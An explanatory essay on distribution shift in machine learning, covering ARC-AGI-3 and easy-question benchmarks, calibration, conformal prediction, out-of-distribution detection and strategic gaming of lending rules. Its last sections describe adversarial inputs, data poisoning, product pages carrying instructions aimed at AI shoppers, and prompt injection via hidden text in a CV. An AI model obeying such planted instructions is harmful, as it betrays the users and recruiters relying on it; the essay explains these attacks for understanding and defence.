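In the standard setup, a model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. With GPT-6 Astra set to low reasoning effort, switching setups raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's results in July. So some of the earlier failures came from losing information between moves, not from an inability to work out unfamiliar rules. More generally, a low score may reflect either competence, an underlying capacity, or performance, how that capacity shows under particular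 constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this distinction from cognitive science.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

It is less clear whether the games were still unfamiliar by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar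 way. Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that a single bad game may be an isolated lapse, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole.

### Easy questions asked several ways

A small change of wording is a very mild covariate shift, and it should not affect a model that has learned a skill. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family was based on a seed question that at least one of five mid-2026 models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

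The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% with four attempts and credit for any success. When they had to be right on every attempt at every variant in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the last two scores ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Some of that fall would happen even if the wording never changed. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop to 86% therefore reflects general unreliability as well as any effect of rewording. The way the seeds were selected also makes the questions harder for models than ordinary easy questions. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

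### Whether broad training closes the gaps or hides them

One view is that distribution shift matters less as training data grows. A self-driving car trained only in San Francisco has no data on snow, but a model trained on much of the internet has data on snow, X-rays from many hospitals and thousands of puzzle games. Few inputs are wholly new to such a model, and it can often work out the new ones from related material. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence for this view, because its designers built the games to be new and models still learned them faster than people.

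The opposing view is that broad training makes the gaps harder to see but doesn't remove them. Rudner and Toner argue that people use language models for so many things that some uses are very likely to fall outside the models' training and testing. Training data also covers some subjects better than others. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* describes an early 2026 test of 3,500 questions that asked models to name exactly what a picture showed, on which the best model scored 47%. Models did relatively well on brands and sports, which are common online, and much worse on nature and culture, where they tended to answer "flower" instead of naming the species. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called GPT-6 Astra's results impressive but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key unknown is how robust the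 ability is. ARC Prize likewise cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding models on engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Of 699 pairings of a model with a task, only 26 earned full credit on every run, 14 earned nothing on every run, and the rest fell in between. The benchmark has no matching set of familiar codebases, so it cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

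Broad training seems to have made failures rarer, and the best models no longer collapse on anything new. But it has also made the remaining failures harder to predict. The developer of the San Francisco car could have listed snow as a gap in advance, but nobody would have guessed from a model's success at research mathematics that it might miscount coffee mugs. One model's results are also a poor guide to where another will fail. The two leaders in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

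## Why stated confidence fails under distribution shift

Lower accuracy would do less harm if confidence fell with it. If a car's camera software classified 60% of night scenes correctly and reported 60% confidence at night, it would still be calibrated, and the car could slow down or return control to the driver. In practice, confidence often falls less than accuracy, and far from the training data it can rise.

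### How a classifier becomes certain about a horse

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from small dogs by weight alone. The training animals weigh between 2 and 12 kg, and logistic regression, one of the simplest probabilistic classifiers, fits this curve for an animal of x kg:

P(dog | x) = 1/(1 + e^−(x − 7))

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by weight, and its logit for "dog" is x − 7 for an animal of x kg. The probability of "dog" is then 50% at 7 kg, 95% at 10 kg and 99.3% at 12 kg. A 500 kg horse has a logit of 493, so the classifier labels it a dog and gives "cat" a probability of about 1 in 10²¹⁴. The logit measures how far an animal is from the boundary between cats and dogs, and the formula has no term for how far it is from the training data.

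Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network has the same flaw. ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, divide the input space into a finite number of regions and compute a linear function in each. An input moving in a straight line away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gaps between the logits almost always keep growing with distance, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 100%.

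Images cannot move infinitely far from the training data, because each pixel has a minimum and maximum brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this keeps a network's confidence from becoming arbitrarily high. Hein and colleagues also found that training a network to give low confidence far from the data reduced overconfidence there without increasing test error.

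### The 2019 comparison

Most real shifts are milder than the change from cats to a horse. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly altered versions of it. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested classifiers on text and online advertising data.

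One method they compared, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the top probability from 67% to 51%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. Another method, dropout, repeats the prediction many times with different random parts of the network switched off, then averages the results. Their ensemble averaged the predictions of ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point.

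The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. A quarter of the distorted test sets had an error above the upper quartile. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted softmax | 13 | 29 | 10 | 16 |
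| Temperature scaling | 5 | 18 | 7 | 13 |
| Dropout | 3 | 17 | 4 | 11 |
| Ensemble | 4 | 11 | 3 | 5 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but much less well on heavily distorted ones, because a T chosen on familiar data corrects only the overconfidence found in that data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a slightly worse Brier score than no adjustment.

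Ensembles did best overall because their members tend to agree near the training data, where they all learned the same answers, and to disagree elsewhere. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 99%, 60% and 1%, the average is only 53%. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under strong distortion, so the advantage did not come from size. Five members gave most of the gain.

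However, an ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Ten logistic classifiers trained on different samples of cats and dogs would disagree slightly about the boundary, but all ten would classify the horse as a dog. Rudner and Toner warn that such agreement gives a false impression of confidence, and that nobody can verify in advance that an ensemble's members will disagree when they should.

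Bayesian methods are a more principled version of the same idea. They replace each of the network's parameters with a probability distribution and average the predictions over the plausible values. Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so results depend on the approximation. Ovadia and colleagues found that the approximation they tested most fully was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but they struggled to make it work on larger datasets.

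### Larger tests on real shifts

Calibration results on artificially blurred images may not predict what happens when a hospital buys a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new scanners, patient populations and wildlife camera locations. Ensembles again improved calibration. So did starting from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and a separate check indicated that this gain came from the pretraining rather than the models' size. Combining ensembles with foundation models gave the best results.

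For single models, the most effective adjustment was to add irrelevant pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten relevant images. This worked even for medical scans. It probably works because no class is right for a picture of a texture, so the pictures raise the fitted temperature and lower confidence on everything. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. In ensembles, which already soften their predictions by averaging, the textures often worsened calibration on shifted images too.

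Two studies from 2026 show how far these results carry over to other data. On satellite images under heavy cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling left one model's calibration error essentially unchanged (40.0 points before and 40.3 after). Ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian-process final layer, which can become less certain away from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods on seven engineering datasets and found that their ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Seven datasets may be too few to reveal a method that is best overall, but engineers cannot assume that the method that works best on photographs will also work best on data about concrete.

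*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging several networks' predictions is the wrong remedy because no single probability can express ignorance. An average of 50% could mean that every network gave 50%, or that half gave 0% and half gave 100%. The paper favours outputs such as a range of probabilities, which would be narrow in the first case and wide in the second. In one example, an ordinary network labelled a photograph of a pug "swing" with 95% confidence, while a network of the kind the paper favours labelled it "Arctic fox" with 33%. Both were wrong, but the second answer was less misleading. The paper's benchmark results also favour such networks, but the comparison it plots uses CIFAR-10, which is far simpler than most real applications.

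### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction does not try to correct the model's probabilities. It uses the model's past errors to put a margin around each new prediction. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and its developer wants intervals that contain the true price 90% of the time. The standard version, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, works like this:

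1. Set aside 99 sold homes that the model did not train on.
2. Score each home by the size of the model's error, |true price − predicted price|.
3. Sort the scores and take number 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, counting from the smallest, as the cutoff. Say it is €40,000.
4. For a new home, output every price within the cutoff of the prediction. A prediction of €300,000 becomes an interval from €260,000 to €340,000.

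If the 99 homes and the new one are exchangeable, the new home's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors. The interval contains the true price exactly when that error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument holds for any model, but a bad model has larger errors and so produces wider intervals.

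The same method works for classifiers. The score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true class. If the cutoff is 0.8, the output is the set of all classes to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

### Why 90% overall can mean 44% for some

The guarantee applies only to average coverage across all cases. Suppose 90 of the 99 homes are in town and 9 are in the country, where prices are harder to predict. The cutoff might cover 86 of the town homes (about 96%) but only 4 of the country ones (about 44%), and the method would still meet its target.

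A separate cutoff for each group solves this. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the ranking argument then applies within each group. However, the developer must choose the groups beforehand, and each group needs enough data. With nine country homes, the cutoff is the ninth-smallest error (0.9 × 10 = 9), which is also the largest. With eight or fewer, no finite cutoff guarantees 90% coverage.

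### What shift does to the guarantee

Now suppose the developer starts selling the model in a region where half the homes are rural. Even if the model is as accurate as before on each type of home, overall coverage falls to about (96% + 44%)/2 = 70%. Barber and colleagues show a similar loss on Australian electricity data, where the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals stayed far below the 90% target for a long period.

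If the developer knows how the mix of homes has changed, a method by Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) can restore the guarantee. Like the correction for night driving, it weights each case by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the share of country homes has risen from 10% to 50%, each country home has a weight of 5 and each town home 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The 90 town homes then have a combined weight of 50, and the nine country homes 45. A new country home adds 5, for a total of 100. The new cutoff is the lowest score that covers calibration homes with a combined weight of at least 90. It must therefore cover at least eight of the nine country homes instead of four.

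This weighting assumes covariate shift, so it cannot correct for a general rise in prices. It also requires the ratio of the two probabilities, which is easy to estimate for two types of home but hard for images with thousands of pixels.

When the shift is unknown, a developer can still bound the loss of coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that this loss is at most the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the housing example the distance is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so coverage cannot fall below 50%. The actual loss was 20 percentage points, half the maximum.

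Barber and colleagues proved a more general bound that lets the developer give some calibration cases more weight than others:

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

The developer fixes the weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, in advance, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the method loses no coverage. If the cases are independent and the distributions of case i and the new case are a distance t apart, dᵢ is at most 2t − t².

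Suppose 49 of the 99 homes sold years ago, in a market at a distance of 0.4 from today's, and the other 50 sold recently, at a distance of 0.02. Then dᵢ is at most 0.64 for the old sales and about 0.04 for the recent ones. With equal weights, the bound on lost coverage is (49 × 0.64 + 50 × 0.04)/100, or about 33 percentage points. Giving the old sales zero weight lowers the bound to (50 × 0.04)/51, or about 4 points, but the cutoff is then based on about half as much data.

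Unlike Tibshirani's method, this one needs no model of how the data changed, and it works for any kind of shift. But the bound is useful only if the distances are small, and estimating them is impractical without knowing the two distributions. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Barber and colleagues show that it still holds when the distances refer only to the model's errors, so a change in features that the model ignores does not weaken it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In one of its examples, the older bound allows a loss of coverage of more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing, while the new one yields an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

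Rudner and Toner object that the standard assumption of conformal prediction does not hold in the settings where models tend to fail and where people most want a guarantee. They add that the violation is often impossible to detect.

### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure

An alternative is to detect unfamiliar inputs and abstain on them. Most detectors take a network trained for another task and measure either the network's uncertainty about the class or the distance between the input's features and those of the training data. The features are the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits.

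Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A network is uncertain about an ordinary, familiar photograph if it contains two of the listed objects, and it can give a confident answer for an unfamiliar input, like the horse. When the score was based on uncertainty, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones across 14 networks trained on ImageNet.

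Distances between features fail for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped. The distance score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

Several obvious remedies also fell short:

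- **More data for a Bayesian model.** More training data reduces uncertainty about the parameters, which is the signal that Bayesian detectors use. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **An extra class for everything else.** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters or mice.
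- **Training the network to be uncertain about outliers.** This improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images.
- **Larger models.** These did better, but even a network pretrained on internet-scale data produced features that overlapped for some familiar and unfamiliar images.

The loss of accuracy on altered images points to a conflict between handling changed inputs and flagging them. A hospital that buys a new scanner wants its model to keep working on the new images, so a detector that rejected them all would be useless. Someone has to decide which changes the model should handle and which it should flag.

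### Whether a universal detector is possible

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no detector can learn to work for every possible shift. One reason is that new kinds of data can overlap with the training data. A cat and a fox can both weigh 6 kg, so a detector that sees only weight can't flag the fox without also flagging the cat.

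Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones. A finite training set always has gaps. Suppose it contains cats of 4.1 and 4.3 kg but no animal of 4.2 kg. The data fit both a world where cats can weigh 4.2 kg and one where only some unknown species does. Any rule for 4.2 kg is wrong in one of those worlds, and more data shrinks the gaps but never removes them all. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different detectors.

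In reply, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that practical detectors may succeed because real shifts are not arbitrary. An unknown species that always weighs exactly 4.2 kg, for example, is implausible. If every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever is within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. With a distance of 5 kg, it would flag the horse. Such a detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough data it accepts nearly all familiar ones. Detection is also possible without a fixed distance if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability density of one of them is sufficiently smooth.

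Both results are correct, but they disagree about which assumptions hold in practice. Assuming a minimum distance is reasonable for a horse among cats or a bug on a zip code, but much less so for a fox, or for a patient whose disease looks like a common one on a scan. Better features could separate some of these cases, but Li and colleagues' results on dogs show that training on the original task does not always produce such features.

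### Language models in new domains

Researchers usually test whether a confidence method fitted to a language model on one kind of question works on another, and several recent results are encouraging. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) trained a probe on trivia questions and found it almost as well calibrated on two other question sets as probes trained on those sets. *BaseCal* (2026), which uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, had almost the same calibration error on new question sets as on familiar ones. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) suggests a possible reason. The relation between confidence and accuracy looks similar across models of different sizes, so it may reflect how language models work in general rather than the topic of the questions.

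However, the *BaseCal* test covered only a small shift, between sets of factual questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new questions in the same domain, but did not consistently carry over from factual knowledge to mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on unfamiliar question sets, but the paper still describes the problem as challenging.

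Calibration error after a change of domain depends greatly on the method. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) moved four methods from mathematics to factual questions. Two methods based on reinforcement learning had calibration errors of 35 and 48 percentage points, and a third had 18. The paper's own method, which trains a separate companion to judge the model's answers, had an error of 10 points.

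## People who adapt their data to a model's rule

A snowy winter changes a model's data whether or not the model exists. Other changes happen because people know that a model is judging them. In strategic classification, people who know something of the rule change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a "Jury", such as a lender, and a "Contestant", such as a loan applicant:

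1. The lender publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each possible set of features.
2. The applicant has features x and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′).
3. The applicant picks the x′ that gives the highest value of the decision minus the cost.
4. The lender succeeds if f(x′), its decision on the changed features, is the right decision for the original x.

The lender therefore has to choose f knowing that x′ will depend on it. This makes the game a special case of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies it as one.

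Hardt and colleagues proved that for some costs of changing features, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. The problem is much easier if each set of features can be assigned a number so that the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. Applicants then aim for the features with the lowest number that the lender accepts, so any rule amounts to a cutoff on that number.

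### Who pays when a lender raises the line

Suppose a lender wants to approve only people with at least a 90% chance of repaying. In its past data, 90% of people with a credit score of 600 repaid, compared with 80% of those with 550, so the lender approves scores of 600 or more. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point costs 0.02, so it is worth gaining up to 50 points, and anyone with a score of at least 550 can reach 600.

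A score of 600 now includes everyone who started between 550 and 600. If the extra points don't affect repayment and the starting scores were evenly spread, only about 85% of these people will repay. The lender's model, calibrated on the old data, still predicts that 90% will.

The lender can correct this by raising the line to 650, which only people who started at 600 or more can afford to reach. It then approves exactly the people it wanted, but many of them have to pay to raise their scores. The last column of the table shows applicants for whom each point costs twice as much, perhaps because they have no savings to pay off a balance early.

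| Original score | Line at 600, points cost 0.02 | Line at 650, points cost 0.02 | Line at 650, points cost 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | Approved, pays 0.80 | Refused | Refused |
| 610 | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays 0.80 | Refused |
| 640 | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays 0.20 | Approved, pays 0.40 |
| 660 | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays nothing |

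The applicant with 610 points already qualified, but now has to spend most of the loan's value to get it. For applicants who pay 0.04 per point, gaining more than 25 isn't worthwhile, so those who started between 600 and 624 get no loan, although they are as likely to repay as anyone else with their score. A line at 625 would let them qualify, but people who pay less per point could reach it from 575, so no single line is right for both groups.

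*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in general, when an institution makes its rule more robust to people changing their data, it also widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups.

### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

Gaming changes the feature but not the outcome, while improvement changes both. An applicant who moves a debt onto a relative's card is gaming the rule. One who pays the debt off may become more likely to repay the next loan. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) similarly contrasts a student who changes schools to get a better class rank with one who studies more.

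A lender cannot tell from past records whether changing a feature would change a borrower's chance of repaying. Suppose 90% of people in the records with low card balances repaid, compared with 70% of people with high ones. These records could fit either of two explanations. Low balances might leave people with more money for repayments, in which case paying down a high balance would raise a borrower's chance from 70% to 90%. Or careful people might tend both to keep low balances and to repay loans, in which case paying down the balance would leave the chance at 70%.

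To find out, the lender needs causal knowledge, for example from an experiment in which it pays down the balances of randomly chosen borrowers. Podimata credits Miller and colleagues with showing in 2020 that designing a rule to encourage improvement and discourage gaming is equivalent to working out what causes the outcome. The lender also needs features that distinguish improvement from gaming. Moving a debt and paying it off produce the same low balance on the card, so the lender would have to know the applicant's total debt, including any owed to relatives.

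Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law describes gaming well, but it has exceptions. An exam that students can pass only by learning the subject remains a good measure even when passing is their goal. A measure can also remain useful if everyone finds it equally easy to game. When every applicant's cost was 0.02 per point, the line at 650 still selected the right people. The trouble began when costs varied, because a high score could then reflect either reliability or a low cost per point. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) points out that gaming can even be informative if the people who find it easiest are also the ones the institution wants.

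### A field experiment in Kenya

Some lending apps decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment in Kenya, where 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. They built an app that imitated these lending apps and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to traits it predicted from their phone use, such as income or intelligence.

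The first stage measured how hard each behaviour was to change. The app recorded people's normal behaviour, then offered randomly chosen payments for single actions, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during the working day.

To predict how people would respond to a whole rule, the researchers assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square. If a rule pays β per action, someone who normally does x₀ actions and now does x gains

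βx − (c/2)(x − x₀)²

which is highest at x = x₀ + β/c. The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The estimated c was 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so the formula predicts only 1.3 more calls but 11 fewer texts. The researchers' robust rule minimises the prediction error after such changes instead of before them. It kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents.

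In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard or a robust rule. They told some people only the target trait and showed others the full rule with a calculator. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), compared with what each person's actual trait called for, across all traits:

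| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule when kept secret.

The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be chance across all the traits together (p = 0.021), but it could easily be chance for income alone (p = 0.495). The 23% figure is less certain. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* repeats the comparison without people whom the researchers had earlier paid to change the same behaviours. The robust rule still had a lower error under disclosure ($4.11 against $4.68), but the standard rule's error was $5.12 when it was secret, so disclosure no longer seemed to harm it. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence.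 Because the traits were fixed, the experiment tested gaming but not improvement.

People also adapt to rules outside experiments. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, cites a study in which people under-reported owning flat-screen televisions by 16% in a later survey because a census had added a question about them, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme, and the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

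### Pages written to win AI recommendations

Companies have long adapted their web pages to search engines. Some now adapt them to language models that answer questions or recommend products, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *E-GEO* (2025) tests how well this works for online shops. It matches 13,746 detailed shopping queries with Amazon listings, has a language model rewrite a listing, and measures how far the product moves in an AI system's ranking. The study compares 15 hand-written rewriting strategies across five such systems. An automatic method that repeatedly improves its rewriting instructions beats all 15 by a substantial margin.

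Such a method searches for the equivalent of the applicant's best response in the lending example. It also lets a seller have a language model rewrite a page for almost nothing. If sellers can raise their scores for free, they can all reach any cutoff, so raising the cutoff no longer separates good products from bad ones.

A rewritten page is not always gaming, however. A seller who adds a true and relevant detail, such as a jacket's exact waterproof rating, helps the shopping agent choose well. *SafeGEO* (2026) isolates the harmful kind by starting with a product that fails one of the shopper's requirements. A language model then writes a page about it, using any of seven techniques and keeping the rest of the page truthful:

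- making the page look independent or authoritative
- claiming without support that the product meets the requirement
- leaving out the caveat that it does not
- adding awards or signs of popularity that have little to do with the requirement
- using expert-sounding language or ratings that don't verify the claim
- formatting the page like a ready-made answer
- inserting an instruction addressed to AI assistants

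Because the product stays the same throughout, a technique that makes an agent more likely to recommend it is gaming. All the techniques shape the evidence, and the last one also tries to give the model orders. Both studies used language models to write the pages, so they show what sellers could do but don't measure how many do it.

### Secrecy, robust rules and retraining

The simplest defence is to keep the rule secret, and the Kenyan results suggest this makes gaming harder. When the app disclosed its rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded. When it named only the target trait, 39% were, so people mostly guessed wrong.

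But secrecy rarely lasts, and it can hurt honest applicants once it begins to fail. Björkegren and colleagues cite a fraudster who spent months working out a lending app's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Suppose the lender in the earlier example responds to such people by secretly raising its line to 650. Fraudsters who discover the new line can still aim for it, but an honest applicant with 610 points doesn't know that 40 more would help, so the lender refuses someone it would have wanted. Secrecy also keeps people from learning which improvements would count, and it doesn't always help the lender. According to Podimata, Ghalme and colleagues found in 2021 that publishing a rule sometimes makes predictions more accurate, because the lender can then anticipate exactly how people will respond.

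Another defence is to use only features that are hard to manipulate. This discards useful information, because some of the most predictive behaviours in the Kenyan data, such as a phone's average battery level, were also easy to manipulate. In simulations based on that data, dropping the features that were easiest to manipulate sometimes made predictions worse, and in extreme cases left nothing predictive enough to use.

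Björkegren and colleagues' robust rule avoids some of this loss by giving manipulable features less weight instead of always dropping them. It is less accurate than the standard rule when nobody is gaming, with an error of $3.74 compared with $3.66 on behaviour recorded before any incentives. It also depends on estimates of what each change costs people, which are expensive to obtain by experiment. The researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments, but the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. Rough estimates may still be good enough, since in simulations rules based on the guesses did much better than standard rules for income and about as well for intelligence.

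Many companies instead retrain the model on recent data whenever people adapt to it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features, of which the first was the most predictive but also the easiest to manipulate. They chose the numbers to show how badly retraining can fail:

| Rule | Weight on the first feature | Average squared error on training data | Average squared error once people respond |
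|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | −0.02 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Robust | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The original rule gives the first feature a large weight, so people manipulate that feature. Retraining on the manipulated data removes nearly all of the weight, so people no longer have a reason to manipulate it. The feature then looks predictive again in the next round's data, and retraining restores the large weight. Each new rule fits its training data far better than it predicts what people do next, so a developer who checked only the training data would be wrongly reassured every time.

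Retraining works better if the developer keeps the data from all earlier rounds. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version of the paper, this cut the average squared error from 3,961 to 8.4 after two rounds of retraining, but getting close to the robust rule's 1.9 took about a thousand rounds. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining on only the latest round nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. Accuracy fell only slightly for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up less accurate than the original.

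## Attacks on a model and pressure to change its answer

Loan applicants spend money or effort to change their own data and get a better decision. Attackers and users can influence a model more directly. An attacker can build an input that makes the model fail, corrupt its training data, or plant instructions in text it will read. A user with no technical skill can pressure it to change a correct answer by insisting that the answer is wrong. The model's confidence gives little warning in any of these four cases, though for different reasons.

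### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail. The best-known examples are images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes changes so small that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier names a different object.

Such attacks work because an input contains many values, and tiny changes to them can add up. Suppose a classifier computes its logit for "cat" as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is +0.5 or −0.5. A photograph of a cat gets a logit of 2, or a probability of 88%. If every pixel changes by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the sum, the logit falls by 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 5, to −3, and the model gives "not a cat" a probability of 95%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the logit by about 0.05.

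The model's confidence comes from the same logit that the attacker has changed, so a confidence score can't reveal the attack. An attacker can even search for a change that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Corrupted training data and hidden instructions

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something false. Suppose a spam filter's training data has ten messages with a certain phrase, all spam, and someone adds 90 more labeled "safe". A filter that fits this data well will give messages with that phrase a 90% chance of being safe. If the held-out data comes from the same collection, it contains the same false labels, and the filter looks perfectly calibrated. Rare subjects are the easiest to poison, since two false copies outnumber a fact that appears only once.

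Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads as part of its work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The post compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the user's text as data, which the database engine never runs. A language model has no such division, because the recruiter's instructions and the CV reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

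Token probabilities don't reveal the attack, because they measure how well each word continues the text, and the text now includes the planted instruction.

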